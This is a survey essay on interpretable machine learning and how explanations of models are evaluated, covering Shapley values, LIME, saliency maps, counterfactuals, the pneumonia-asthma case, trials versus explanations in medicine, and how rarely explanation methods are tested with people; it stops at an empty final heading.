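# Evaluating explanations of machine-learning models, and where black-box models fall short

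## Black boxes, interpretable models and explanations

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to past examples. A lender can give a learning algorithm the records of earlier borrowers, including who repaid, and get back a function that estimates a new applicant's risk. Banks, courts and hospitals use such functions to help decide who gets credit, who is released before trial and who needs urgent treatment. Some models are short enough to fit on an index card. Others contain millions of numbers, and nobody, including the engineers who built them, can follow how those numbers produce a particular result. Researchers in interpretability, also called explainable AI, try to solve this problem by building models that people can follow or by using a separate method to explain an existing model's outputs. The second approach raises the question of how anyone could check that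 the explanation is right.

### Two kinds of black box

A black-box model is a model whose workings people cannot follow. According to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or it may be proprietary and kept secret by its owner; some models are both too complicated and proprietary.

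Deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple arithmetic, are the standard example of a complicated model. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned numbers and carries out about 10 billion operations to label one picture. ResNet's design is public, but that does not make those operations easier to follow.

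A secret model can be quite simple. COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, appears to be one. Its maker, Northpointe, documents the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of five terms, but does not disclose the weights. The terms are age, age at first arrest, and three subscales covering history of violence, education and work, and past noncompliance. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) calls COMPAS complicated as well as proprietary, because its questionnaire collects 137 variables, whereas Rudin's own paper lists it as proprietary but not complicated. The difference is mostly about whether one counts the variables in the questionnaire or the terms in the formula. The formula itself is known only from Northpointe's description. When Rudin and colleagues partly reconstructed the score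 from Florida records, it did not seem to vary linearly with age, contrary to the documentation, and no outsider can settle the matter without seeing the model.

Researchers can see which variables go into a complicated but public model and can study its parts, whereas they may not even be able to submit test cases to a simple secret one. Rudin adds that secrecy can lead to more complicated models, because outsiders could reverse-engineer a secret model with very few variables, which gives its owner a reason to add more. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) similarly separates access, released code and documentation from the question of whether anyone understands the mechanism.

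### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

An interpretable model is one whose designer has constrained its form so that people can follow how it reaches its output. The designer might limit the number of variables, require each variable to contribute a separate term to a sum, or require that estimated risk never fall as debts rise. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training.

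Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, contrasts transparency, which concerns how a model works, with post-hoc interpretability, which covers any other useful information one can extract from it, whether or not this sheds light on the mechanism. Lipton looks for transparency at three levels:

- **The whole model.** A person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton's word for this is simulatability, which other researchers also use for something they can measure: how well a person predicts the model's output from the input and an explanation.
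- **The parts.** Every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning (decomposability).
- **The training algorithm.** One can prove things about how training behaves, for example that it converges to a single solution.

A model can be transparent at one level but not at another. We can prove a lot about how linear models train, but a linear model with thousands of features is too big to hold in mind, and heavily engineered features have no plain meaning. Lipton thinks a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Readable weights can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy or weak immunity. Calling a model "linear" or a "decision tree" is therefore little evidence that it is interpretable. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*,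 Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers should test claims of built-in interpretability as strictly as post-hoc explanations. They give the example of attention, the weights a language model uses to combine the words of a text. Researchers had treated these weights as a ready-made explanation until later experiments cast doubt on them.

Rudin prefers interpretable models because their calculations are their own explanations. She argues that a post-hoc explanation that matched a black box perfectly would equal the black box, making the original unnecessary. That seems right for explanations of the whole model, but it has less force against an explanation of a single case, which can be both short and exactly true. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call interpretability global when people know which patterns are present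 in general, and local when they know the reasons for one decision, such as a refused loan. Rudin herself describes a credit model with hundreds of alternative grounds for refusal, where a given applicant needs to see only one that applied, such as a recent missed payment together with a high share of delinquent accounts.

People easily confuse two qualities of an explanation, whether it is global or local. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the way the model reaches its output. Rudin points out that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions while relying on quite different features, so matching the output is not enough. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, whether or not it is faithful. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions and another, trained on human players' explanations of their own play, supplies the reasons.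 Training makes those reasons more like what a person would have said, but nothing ties them to the computation that chose the action. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be a judge who believes a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction of reoffending. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people. Faithfulness is harder to measure because they have to use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes it as an open validation problem.

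### How the main methods work

Suppose a lender's model counts risk points. Low income adds 2 points, a past default adds 1, and the two together add 2 more. The lender refuses anyone with 3 points or more, so an applicant with a low income and a past default scores 5 and gets no loan. A model this small needs no special method to explain it. As Lundberg and Lee (2017) remark in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. But a reader can use this small model to check each explanation method by hand.

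**Shapley values.** A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its share of the output. In the loan case, the extra 2 points are hard to assign because they belong to neither feature alone. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, divide them by adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging each one's contribution.

| Order | Points from low income | Points from past default |
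|---|---|---|
| Income first | 2 | 3 |
| Default first | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 2 |

Income gets 3, default gets 2, and the two add up to the score of 5. In general, the value for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any group that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With two features it is always one half.

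Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have three properties: the numbers sum to the model's output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every combination of features. Exact values take a lot of computation because even thirty features form more than a billion combinations, so Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, uses a sample of them to estimate the values.

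*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also points out that the answer is unique only after someone has fixed $v$, that is, decided what "absent" means. In the table, an absent feature means that the applicant does not have that risk factor, whether low income or a past default. SHAP instead averages the model's output over the values the missing feature might take. Suppose that half of all applicants have low incomes and half have a past default, independently of each other. The average score is then 2, and the same applicant's Shapley values become 1.75 for income and 1.25 for default, which add up to the applicant's 3 points above average. Both sets of values are correct, but the table's values compare the applicant with someone who has neither risk factor, while SHAP's use the average applicant as the baseline.

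**Local surrogates.** A surrogate model is a simple model that someone fits to imitate a black box, everywhere or near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known local version, LIME. It starts by describing the input in components that people recognise, such as the presence or absence of each word in a text or each patch of an image. It then switches off components at random, many times over, and records the black box's output for each altered input. Finally it fits a small model to those records, giving more weight to the inputs most like the original. Formally, the explanation of a case $x$ is

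$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the black box, $g$ a candidate from a class $G$ of simple models, $z$ an altered input and $z'$ its description in components. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ moves away from $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of components $g$ may use. Ribeiro and colleagues state that a good fit near one case does not imply a good fit elsewhere.

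The loan model has only four combinations to try. If all four count equally, the best linear fit with a constant term gives income 3 and default 2, the same as the table. As the weights concentrate on the combinations nearest the applicant, the coefficients rise towards 4 and 3, the points the applicant would lose if only that feature were removed. Someone therefore has to choose how much more weight to give nearby combinations. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weighting that makes this kind of regression return Shapley values, and it differs from the one LIME uses.

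**Saliency maps.** For images, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, proposed a much cheaper attribution. A network computes a score $S_c(I)$ for each class $c$, such as "dog", from the pixels of an image $I$. Near a given image $I_0$, a linear function approximates that score:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

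The entries of $w$ are gradients, the rates at which the score changes as each pixel changes. The method takes their absolute values, keeps the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel, and displays the result as a heat map. It needs only one backward pass through the network. Maps of single pixels tend to be noisy, so a later variant, Grad-CAM, works on one of the network's internal layers. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes how Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each channel of that layer, weights the channels by these averages, and keeps only the regions that raise the score.

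A feature's gradient measures how sensitive the model's output is to that feature, whereas its Shapley value measures how much the feature contributed to the output. In a linear model with independent features, the gradient for income is the weight on income. The Shapley value is that weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's income and the average income, so it is zero for an applicant with an average income, however large the weight.

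**Counterfactuals.** A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who earns £30,000 and would have received the loan on £45,000. To find such a statement, they search for an input $x'$ close to the real one, $x$, at which the model $f$ gives the desired output $y'$:

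$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x'), \qquad d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The first term pulls the output towards the target, and the search raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough. The distance $d$ divides the change in each feature $k$ by $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how much it usually varies. This distance also favours changing only a few features.

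The choice of distance matters a great deal. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, then looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, one student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed an impossible 8.4. With the distance above, the same student only needed to raise the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

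The loan applicant has two counterfactuals. Without the low income the score would have been 1, and without the past default it would have been 2, so either change would have secured the loan. The Shapley values do not show this. Subtracting the default's share of 2 from the score of 5 leaves 3, which is still a refusal. The attribution splits the joint points between the two features, whereas removing either feature removes all of those points. The counterfactuals do not show how much each feature contributed to the score, and one is no use as advice, since nobody can undo a past default. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals for this reason. Rudin replies that lenders should show the one that is easiest for the applicant to achieve, but that they rarely know how hard a change would be.

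### Defining interpretability

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain a system to a human, or to present it "in understandable terms". This definition covers both interpretable models and post-hoc explanations, and it makes success depend on a person's understanding. It includes no way to measure that understanding. They concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive, and they hope to reach working definitions through experiments.

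Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, argue that such definitions cannot guide testing or design, and they propose four formal conditions instead. The user must be able to predict the model's outputs, the model must keep only the information the task needs, its concepts must mean the same as the user's, and it must come from a class of models the user can reason about. They consider prediction alone insufficient and, taken literally, impossible to check, because there are $2^{100}$ possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels.

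Rudin doubts that an all-purpose definition of interpretability can exist, because what helps people follow a model depends on the domain. A model of credit records is easier to follow if it uses few variables, since people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. Using few pixels doesn't make a model of photographs easier to follow, but people may be able to follow one that compares parts of a bird with typical heads and feathers from known species. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) compares listing every interpretability metric to listing every performance metric, and judges both futile. The conditions that Barbiero and colleagues propose only partly avoid this problem, since the last one requires a linear model for users who can reason only in linear terms and permits other models for other users. Their scheme may fix the form of a definition, but someone still has to supply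 the content for each domain and group of users, which is most of what Rudin claims.

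## When a model needs explaining and when testing is enough

Making a model understandable takes work and can reduce its accuracy, so it matters which models need explaining. Doshi-Velez and Kim do not think every model does. They trace the need for explanation to incompleteness, a gap between what people want from a system and what they have managed to specify in its objective and tests.

### The argument from incompleteness

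The argument has three premises:

1. People want some things from a system, such as safety or fairness, that they cannot fully express as a quantity to optimise or a list of tests to pass.
2. A system can therefore score well on everything its designers measure and still make errors that the scores do not show.
3. Someone who can see how the system reaches its outputs may notice such an error, even if nobody thought to test for it.

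Doshi-Velez and Kim conclude that explanations are one way to make the effects of these gaps visible, which leaves room for other checks. Their argument assumes that the explanation is faithful, since an unfaithful one could hide the error people are looking for, and that the reader knows the subject well enough to recognise the error.

Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is and take that into account. A small dataset or a poor sensor also adds variance that can be measured. Incompleteness produces a bias of unknown size, because the system is estimating or optimising something other than what people care about. As Kim put it in a 2017 tutorial, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, "More data or more clever algorithm won't help." Collecting more data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

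Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations in which such gaps arise. Safety is the most familiar. Engineers cannot list every way a semi-autonomous car might fail. Checking the output for every possible input would take too long, and they might not recognise every bad output. Another situation is ethics, where a lender may want a fair model but be unable to define fairness completely. Even if the lender names groups to protect, it may overlook other biases. For example, nobody intended to build gender bias into word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software, and researchers noticed it only afterwards.

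Mismatched objectives arise when designers optimise a stand-in for the real goal. A clinical system might choose the treatment that best controls cholesterol and ignore whether patients will keep taking it. Scientific understanding is even harder to define as a goal, because we can't state completely what counts as knowledge. Two goals may also each have an exact definition and still conflict, as privacy and predictive accuracy often do, so people have to decide case by case how much of one to give up for the other.

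The case for explanation is strongest in safety and ethics, which both involve errors that an informed reader could spot. It is weaker where goals conflict. An explanation may show a hospital what it would lose by protecting privacy more strictly, but the hospital still has to decide how much privacy is worth. In science, the explanation is often the researcher's goal rather than a way to check something else.

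The need for explanation can also shrink over time. Once researchers had formal definitions of privacy and of some kinds of fairness, they could work on both rigorously without making models interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim also say that a system needs no explanation if its errors have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated it in real use so well that they trust the system despite its imperfections. Their examples include ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Collision avoidance can only meet the second condition, because its errors can kill. Kim's tutorial gives another reason to do without explanation, to stop people from gaming the system.

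### The pneumonia model

The standard example of an error that accuracy scores did not reveal comes from a mid-1990s healthcare project. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and, for those patients, safer.

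Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard weighted-sum model. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher predicted risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The team also tried a less accurate method that learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

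Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described a true pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In symbols, with $t$ standing for the treatment a patient received,

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) = \sum_{t} P(t \mid \text{asthma})\; P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}, t)$$

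Suppose that 95% of asthma patients went to intensive care and 5% of them died, while 30% of those who didn't go died. The overall death rate for asthma patients would be 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30%, or 6.25%, well below the 10.86% for all patients in the dataset that Caruana and colleagues later used. A model that learns the 6.25% rate meets its training objective, but someone deciding whether to send an asthma patient home needs to know the 30% death rate without intensive care.

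The team decided against testing the neural networks on patients and chose logistic regression. They knew several ways to repair the asthma error in a network, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthma patients, but they worried that it might contain other errors they couldn't see. For instance, if pregnant women had also received unusually intensive treatment, a network might have learned to send them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see and change the weight it gave to asthma.

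The team saw the error in the rules and inferred that the neural network shared it, but nobody saw it in the network itself. Caruana and colleagues write that the networks had "certainly" learned it, whereas Caruana (2017), in slides for a talk, says only that they probably had. The inference is reasonable because both methods learned from the same kind of records, but an interpretable model can only reveal patterns that it has learned itself.

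Caruana and colleagues showed how much the rules had missed when they returned to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They fitted a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, which has the form

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the predicted probability of death and $g$ converts it to log odds. Each $f_j$ is a curve showing how one feature raises or lowers the risk, and each $f_{ij}$ is a heat map for a pair of features. The model had 46 single-feature terms and 10 pairs, so a doctor could look through all of them. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for boosted trees. The old networks had beaten logistic regression on these data by about 0.02, so the readable model lost little accuracy, if any.

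The model found the asthma pattern again and also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. The researchers suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained these patterns too. According to the abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s network had probably also learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, but the rule-based system had not, so nobody knew to look for them. The heart-rate curve revealed a different problem in the data, which contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had recorded every rate in that range as zero, meaning normal.

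### Whether better testing would have found the error

The usual test, which scores a model on patients held back from training, could not have found the asthma error. Those patients had received the same care as the ones in the training data, so the same pattern held for them, and rating asthma as low risk improved the score. Checking accuracy on asthma patients alone would have missed the error for the same reason.

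A different test might have worked: giving the network two patients who differed only in whether they had asthma, and seeing that the predicted risk was lower for the one with asthma. Testing all 46 features this way is manageable, although there are 1,035 pairs of features and a network's response to asthma may vary from patient to patient. A doctor would still have had to look at the results and find them odd. LIME also builds its explanations by changing inputs and watching the output, so a thorough test of this kind comes close to being an explanation.

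If the records had included each patient's treatment, a model could in principle have estimated the risk separately for each kind of care. But hospitals gave nearly all asthma patients intensive treatment, so the records would have contained few cases without it, and Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to withhold care to create them. A clinical trial of the network might have revealed the problem through the deaths of asthma patients sent home on its predictions, but reading the rules revealed it before any patient was at risk.

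Caruana (2022) notes that the unrepaired model still suits a health insurer, which wants to know how patients fare under the care they actually get, and that the model needs repair only before it guides treatment. A supporter of testing could fairly reply that the mistake was to validate a model for one question and use it for another, and that careful thought about the data might have prevented this. In this case, though, people thought about the data because they noticed the odd rule.

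### The case for relying on trials

The philosopher Alex John London gives the best-known argument against requiring explanations in medicine. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether to require them and found no consensus. They identified London as the leading advocate of putting accuracy first.

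London starts with medicine, where doctors use drugs because experience and trials show that they help, even if no one knows how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and researchers still can't say why lithium stabilises mood. London adds that trials are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain their results. For example, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until a series of trials showed that they were wrong. Blackman and Veerapen also quote a paper on drugs that doctors gave after heart attacks to prevent irregular heartbeats, but that increased deaths from irregular heartbeats.

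On this view, demanding an explanation can do harm. Doctors who choose a less accurate model because they can follow it will miss diagnoses that the better model would have made. They may also mistake the associations in an understandable model for causes. Caruana and colleagues give the same warning about their own model, whose estimated risk jumps at ages 67 and 86. They suggest the jump at 67 might reflect retirement and changes in insurance, but they cannot rule out chance or the influence of other variables.

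Chan's *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023) argues that physicians should avoid straightforward uses of black boxes, but calls London's point the best objection to that view. Doshi-Velez and Kim already grant something close to London's point when they exempt well-validated problems from the need for explanation. The disagreement is mostly about how much a successful trial proves.

A trial tests a model only under the conditions it sampled. If a model makes no serious error in 3,000 independent cases, we can be 95% confident that its rate of such errors is below about one in 1,000, but only for cases from the same population. Grote, whom Blackman and Veerapen quote, argues that this is a bigger problem for models than for drugs. Researchers often expect a drug's effect to carry over from a trial to ordinary practice, whereas a model can get much worse in another hospital in the same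 city. Grote's example is a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting.

Blackman and Veerapen reply that this is a problem of training data, which developers can address by being open about how they built and tested the model. A doctor can compare a patient with the people in the training data, just as a doctor prescribing lithium can check whether the trials included people of the patient's age. They add that a model with sensible-looking explanations may still fail in a new place. The Thai example supports them to some extent, because staff didn't need an explanation of the model to see that images were ungradable. Comparing patients helps less when a model relies on something other than the patient, such as the hospital workflow patterns that one sepsis model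 used. To judge whether a trial's result will hold in a new place, people need some idea of what the model relies on.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, answer the charge that preferring interpretable models is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that an accurate model does not necessarily improve patients' health, because doctors respond differently to an algorithm's output than to their own judgement or a colleague's. This is a good reason to distrust accuracy scores, but not to distrust a trial that measures patients' outcomes when doctors use the model.

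In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue for using both trials and explanations. They want thorough evaluation by default, and they would use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before a trial begins. Trials are slow and expensive, they often enrol unrepresentative patients, and many fail. The pneumonia project is a good example of such screening. The history of false theories that London recounts suggests some caution, though, because a surprising pattern may turn out to be a discovery. An implausible explanation is therefore a better reason to investigate a model than to reject it.

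Cinà and colleagues also question the comparison with drugs. Hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines, because someone has to understand how a complex device can fail. By the same reasoning, some people need to understand a model, but not necessarily every doctor or patient.

### Certification in place of explanation

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers stop giving users post-hoc explanations of complex models and instead have experts certify how well the models perform. It draws a comparison with acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used safely for decades on the strength of clinical testing, without fully understanding how it works. Patients rely on a prescription because they trust a qualified doctor, and Afroogh and colleagues think users could rely on a certified model in the same way.

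The proposal calls for standard tests in each field, expert panels with their own criteria, and certificates that document performance under controlled conditions. Auditors would then track accuracy across settings, and networks of experts could challenge a model's outputs. These later checks partly address the worry about trials because they would continue after the model goes into use, but they would still find some errors only after they had occurred.

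Afroogh and colleagues reject the compromise of having experts check the explanations as well, because an expert who approves an unfaithful explanation only gives it authority. They argue that if the explanation were completely faithful, the model would no longer be a black box and would need no separate explanation. This is a stronger form of Rudin's point about perfect explanations, and it too is weaker against explanations of single cases. An expert can check a counterfactual, for example, by running the model on the changed input.

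They acknowledge that certification has its own problems. Expert panels may share their discipline's biases, delay useful systems or serve powerful interests, and people without access to certified experts could lose out.

The proposal is also narrower than its title suggests. It does not cover models that are interpretable from the start, and it lets developers use model analysis to find and correct errors. In the pneumonia case, a panel that had tested the network only against hospital records would have certified it despite the asthma error. A panel whose doctors had read the rules, or whose developers had probed the network's response to each feature, could have stopped it. Afroogh and colleagues would allow either approach. They object to giving post-hoc explanations to the model's users, on the testable grounds that such explanations are often unfaithful and can make users worse at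 spotting the model's mistakes.

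## Three levels of evaluation: real tasks, simplified tasks and proxies

In 2017, researchers usually defended an explanation method in one of two ways. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that people must be able to interpret it. Others declared a class of models, such as rule lists, interpretable and then tried to make models of that class more accurate. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that both approaches relied on "you'll know it when you see it". They found the intuitions reasonable but too imprecise to settle whether all rule lists are equally interpretable, or how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (typical examples that stand for many cases). They proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in who takes part and how close the task is to real use.

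### Tests with people and tests without

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users on their real task. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors should use it to make diagnoses, and researchers should measure something that matters in that work, such as how many errors the doctors catch. In other applications, they might measure whether users discover new facts or discriminate less. Doshi-Velez and Kim also mention homework-hint software, which researchers can judge by students' scores on a later test. Experts are easier to recruit if they do only a shorter part of the task, but this is still the most expensive kind of test. A good result is strong evidence that the explanation helps these users with this task, but much weaker evidence about other users and tasks.

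Doshi-Velez and Kim add that an important baseline is how much people's explanations help other people with the same task. They don't say why, but comparing a system's explanations with no explanation only shows whether they help at all. If a colleague's explanation raises doctors' accuracy by ten points and the system's raises it by two, better explanations are possible. If the colleague's doesn't help either, explanations may be of little use for that task. This comparison only measures usefulness, since a colleague explains the patient's condition and not the model's calculation.

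Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one, usually with lay people, who cost less than doctors and are available in larger numbers. It suits general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure, because researchers can hold everything else in an artificial task constant. A good result supports a general claim about what people can understand, but not yet a claim that doctors will make better diagnoses. Without a real goal, researchers also have to decide what counts as success. Doshi-Velez and Kim want a measure that depends only on the quality of the explanation, not on whether the model's prediction was correct, and they suggest three experiments:

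- **Binary forced choice.** People see two explanations and pick the better one.
- **Forward simulation.** People see an explanation and an input, and predict the model's output.
- **Counterfactual simulation.** People see an explanation, an input and an output, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

Forced choice measures plausibility, so people can prefer an unfaithful explanation. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) warns that an explanation can persuade people that they understand a model when they don't. The two simulation tasks have right answers. In the earlier loan example, where 3 points meant refusal, the applicant's Shapley values were 3 for low income and 2 for the past default. Someone who reads these values as points would expect the lender to refuse a second applicant who has a low income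 but no default. But that applicant scores 2 and gets the loan. Forward simulation would reveal the misunderstanding if researchers asked about new applicants. If they asked only about the first one, people could add the two numbers and answer correctly without understanding the model.

Doshi-Velez and Kim count an older test of topic models as a form of forward simulation. Topic models group the words in a collection of documents into themes. In the test, researchers add a word that doesn't belong to the list for one theme, and people who understand the theme should be able to pick it out.

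Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human subjects. Researchers choose a formal property as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, such as the depth of a decision tree or sparsity (how few variables a model uses), and compute a score. This costs little and needs no ethics approval. It also turns the search for better explanations into an optimisation problem, though often a hard one. A good score is evidence about human understanding only if earlier experiments showed that people did better with models that scored well. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend proxies mainly for kinds of model that researchers have already tested on people. They also accept proxies when a method is not yet mature or when human experiments would be unethical.

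Their general rule is that the evaluation should match the claim. A researcher who claims to help doctors needs an experiment with doctors, or at least with people doing a closely related task. Formal scores are enough if the claim is only that a method fits sparse models more accurately.

### Linking the levels

The three levels are supposed to support one another. Studies of real tasks should show what a simplified task has to preserve, and experiments with people should show which proxies are worth optimising. For instance, before a lender treats sparsity as an advantage in a credit model, someone should have shown that people are better at predicting what sparse models will do or at correcting their mistakes.

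Checking each link separately is not enough. Suppose that, across many explanation methods, a proxy has correlation $r_{PS}$ with scores on a simplified task, and those scores have correlation $r_{SR}$ with results on the real task. The correlation between the proxy and the real results then has only this lower limit:

$$r_{PR} \ge r_{PS}\,r_{SR} - \sqrt{(1-r_{PS}^2)(1-r_{SR}^2)}$$

If both links have a correlation of 0.7, the limit is 0.49 − 0.51, or just below zero. So the proxy could predict results on the simplified task well, and those could predict results on the real task well, even if the proxy couldn't predict real results at all. Researchers therefore need some direct comparisons between proxies and real tasks, which Doshi-Velez and Kim list as an open problem.

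They proposed to find these links with a large matrix. Each row would be a real task, each column a method, and each entry a measure of how well people did that task with that method. One entry might record how much a decision tree of depth less than four helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. Matrix factorisation would then look for a few hidden factors behind the entries:

$$y_{tm} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} u_{tk}\,v_{mk}$$

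Here $y_{tm}$ is performance on task $t$ with method $m$, $u_{tk}$ is how much the task depends on factor $k$, and $v_{mk}$ is how much of that factor the method provides. Streaming services use the same technique to predict which films a customer will like from other customers' ratings. A matrix of 50 tasks and 20 methods has 1,000 entries, but a model with three factors has only 3 × (50 + 20) = 210 numbers to estimate, so researchers could run some of the experiments and predict the rest. If a single factor helped on every task, all tasks would rank the methods in the same order, so the model needs at least two factors for one method to be best at the bedside and another best for an audit.

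Factorisation returns only numbers, which someone has to interpret. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested some possible interpretations that researchers could test cheaply on simplified tasks. Tasks may differ in whether people need to understand the whole model or one decision, how much time they have, and how expert they are. Preventing medical errors at the bedside and finding abusive posts on social media might call for similar explanations, because both require a quick decision about one case. A scientist studying a large biological dataset, however, may have days. Experts may prefer a larger model that confirms what they know to a smaller, more opaque one.

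Another candidate is which part of the problem is incompletely specified, and how severely. One person may be generally curious about how self-driving cars make decisions, while another may want to check a specific list of sensor readings that would send a car 10 centimetres off the road.

The factors suggested for methods concern "cognitive chunks", the units that make up an explanation. A chunk may be a raw feature, a concept that means something to an expert, such as "neurological disorder", or a whole example. It may matter how many chunks there are, whether some are defined in terms of others, how they combine, and how the explanation expresses uncertainty.

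### How often researchers test explanations on people

The three levels became standard vocabulary, and *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) still uses them to classify evaluations. Experiments with people remain uncommon.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested tests with people, such as "user evaluation". The team reviewed those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, included such a test. The true share is probably higher, because a paper can include a user study without mentioning it in the title or abstract, but Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would bring it to only 7%. Some of the 128 studies were also weak.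 Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, some used only two or three experts, and many asked little more than whether participants found a method explainable.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to answer questions about 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 11% included user studies, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 77% proposed a new method. The figures are approximate, since the team checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. They also exclude conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. An earlier review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), found user studies in one paper in five and only anecdotal evidence in one in three. The two reviews cover different sets of papers, so comparing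 them can't show whether practice has improved.

A low share can be acceptable. Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule allows a paper on optimisation to use proxies, and Suh and colleagues accept that experts can check a scientific discovery directly. A low share is a problem when nobody has validated the proxies, or when a paper makes claims about people without testing those claims. Even among the 237 relevant papers whose abstracts suggested human involvement, 109 had no human evaluation.

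Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 12% had run a user study to check their explanations, and 44% said that not knowing how to check quality was a problem. Three quarters nevertheless found the methods moderately or significantly helpful, though people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer.

### Claims that could turn out false

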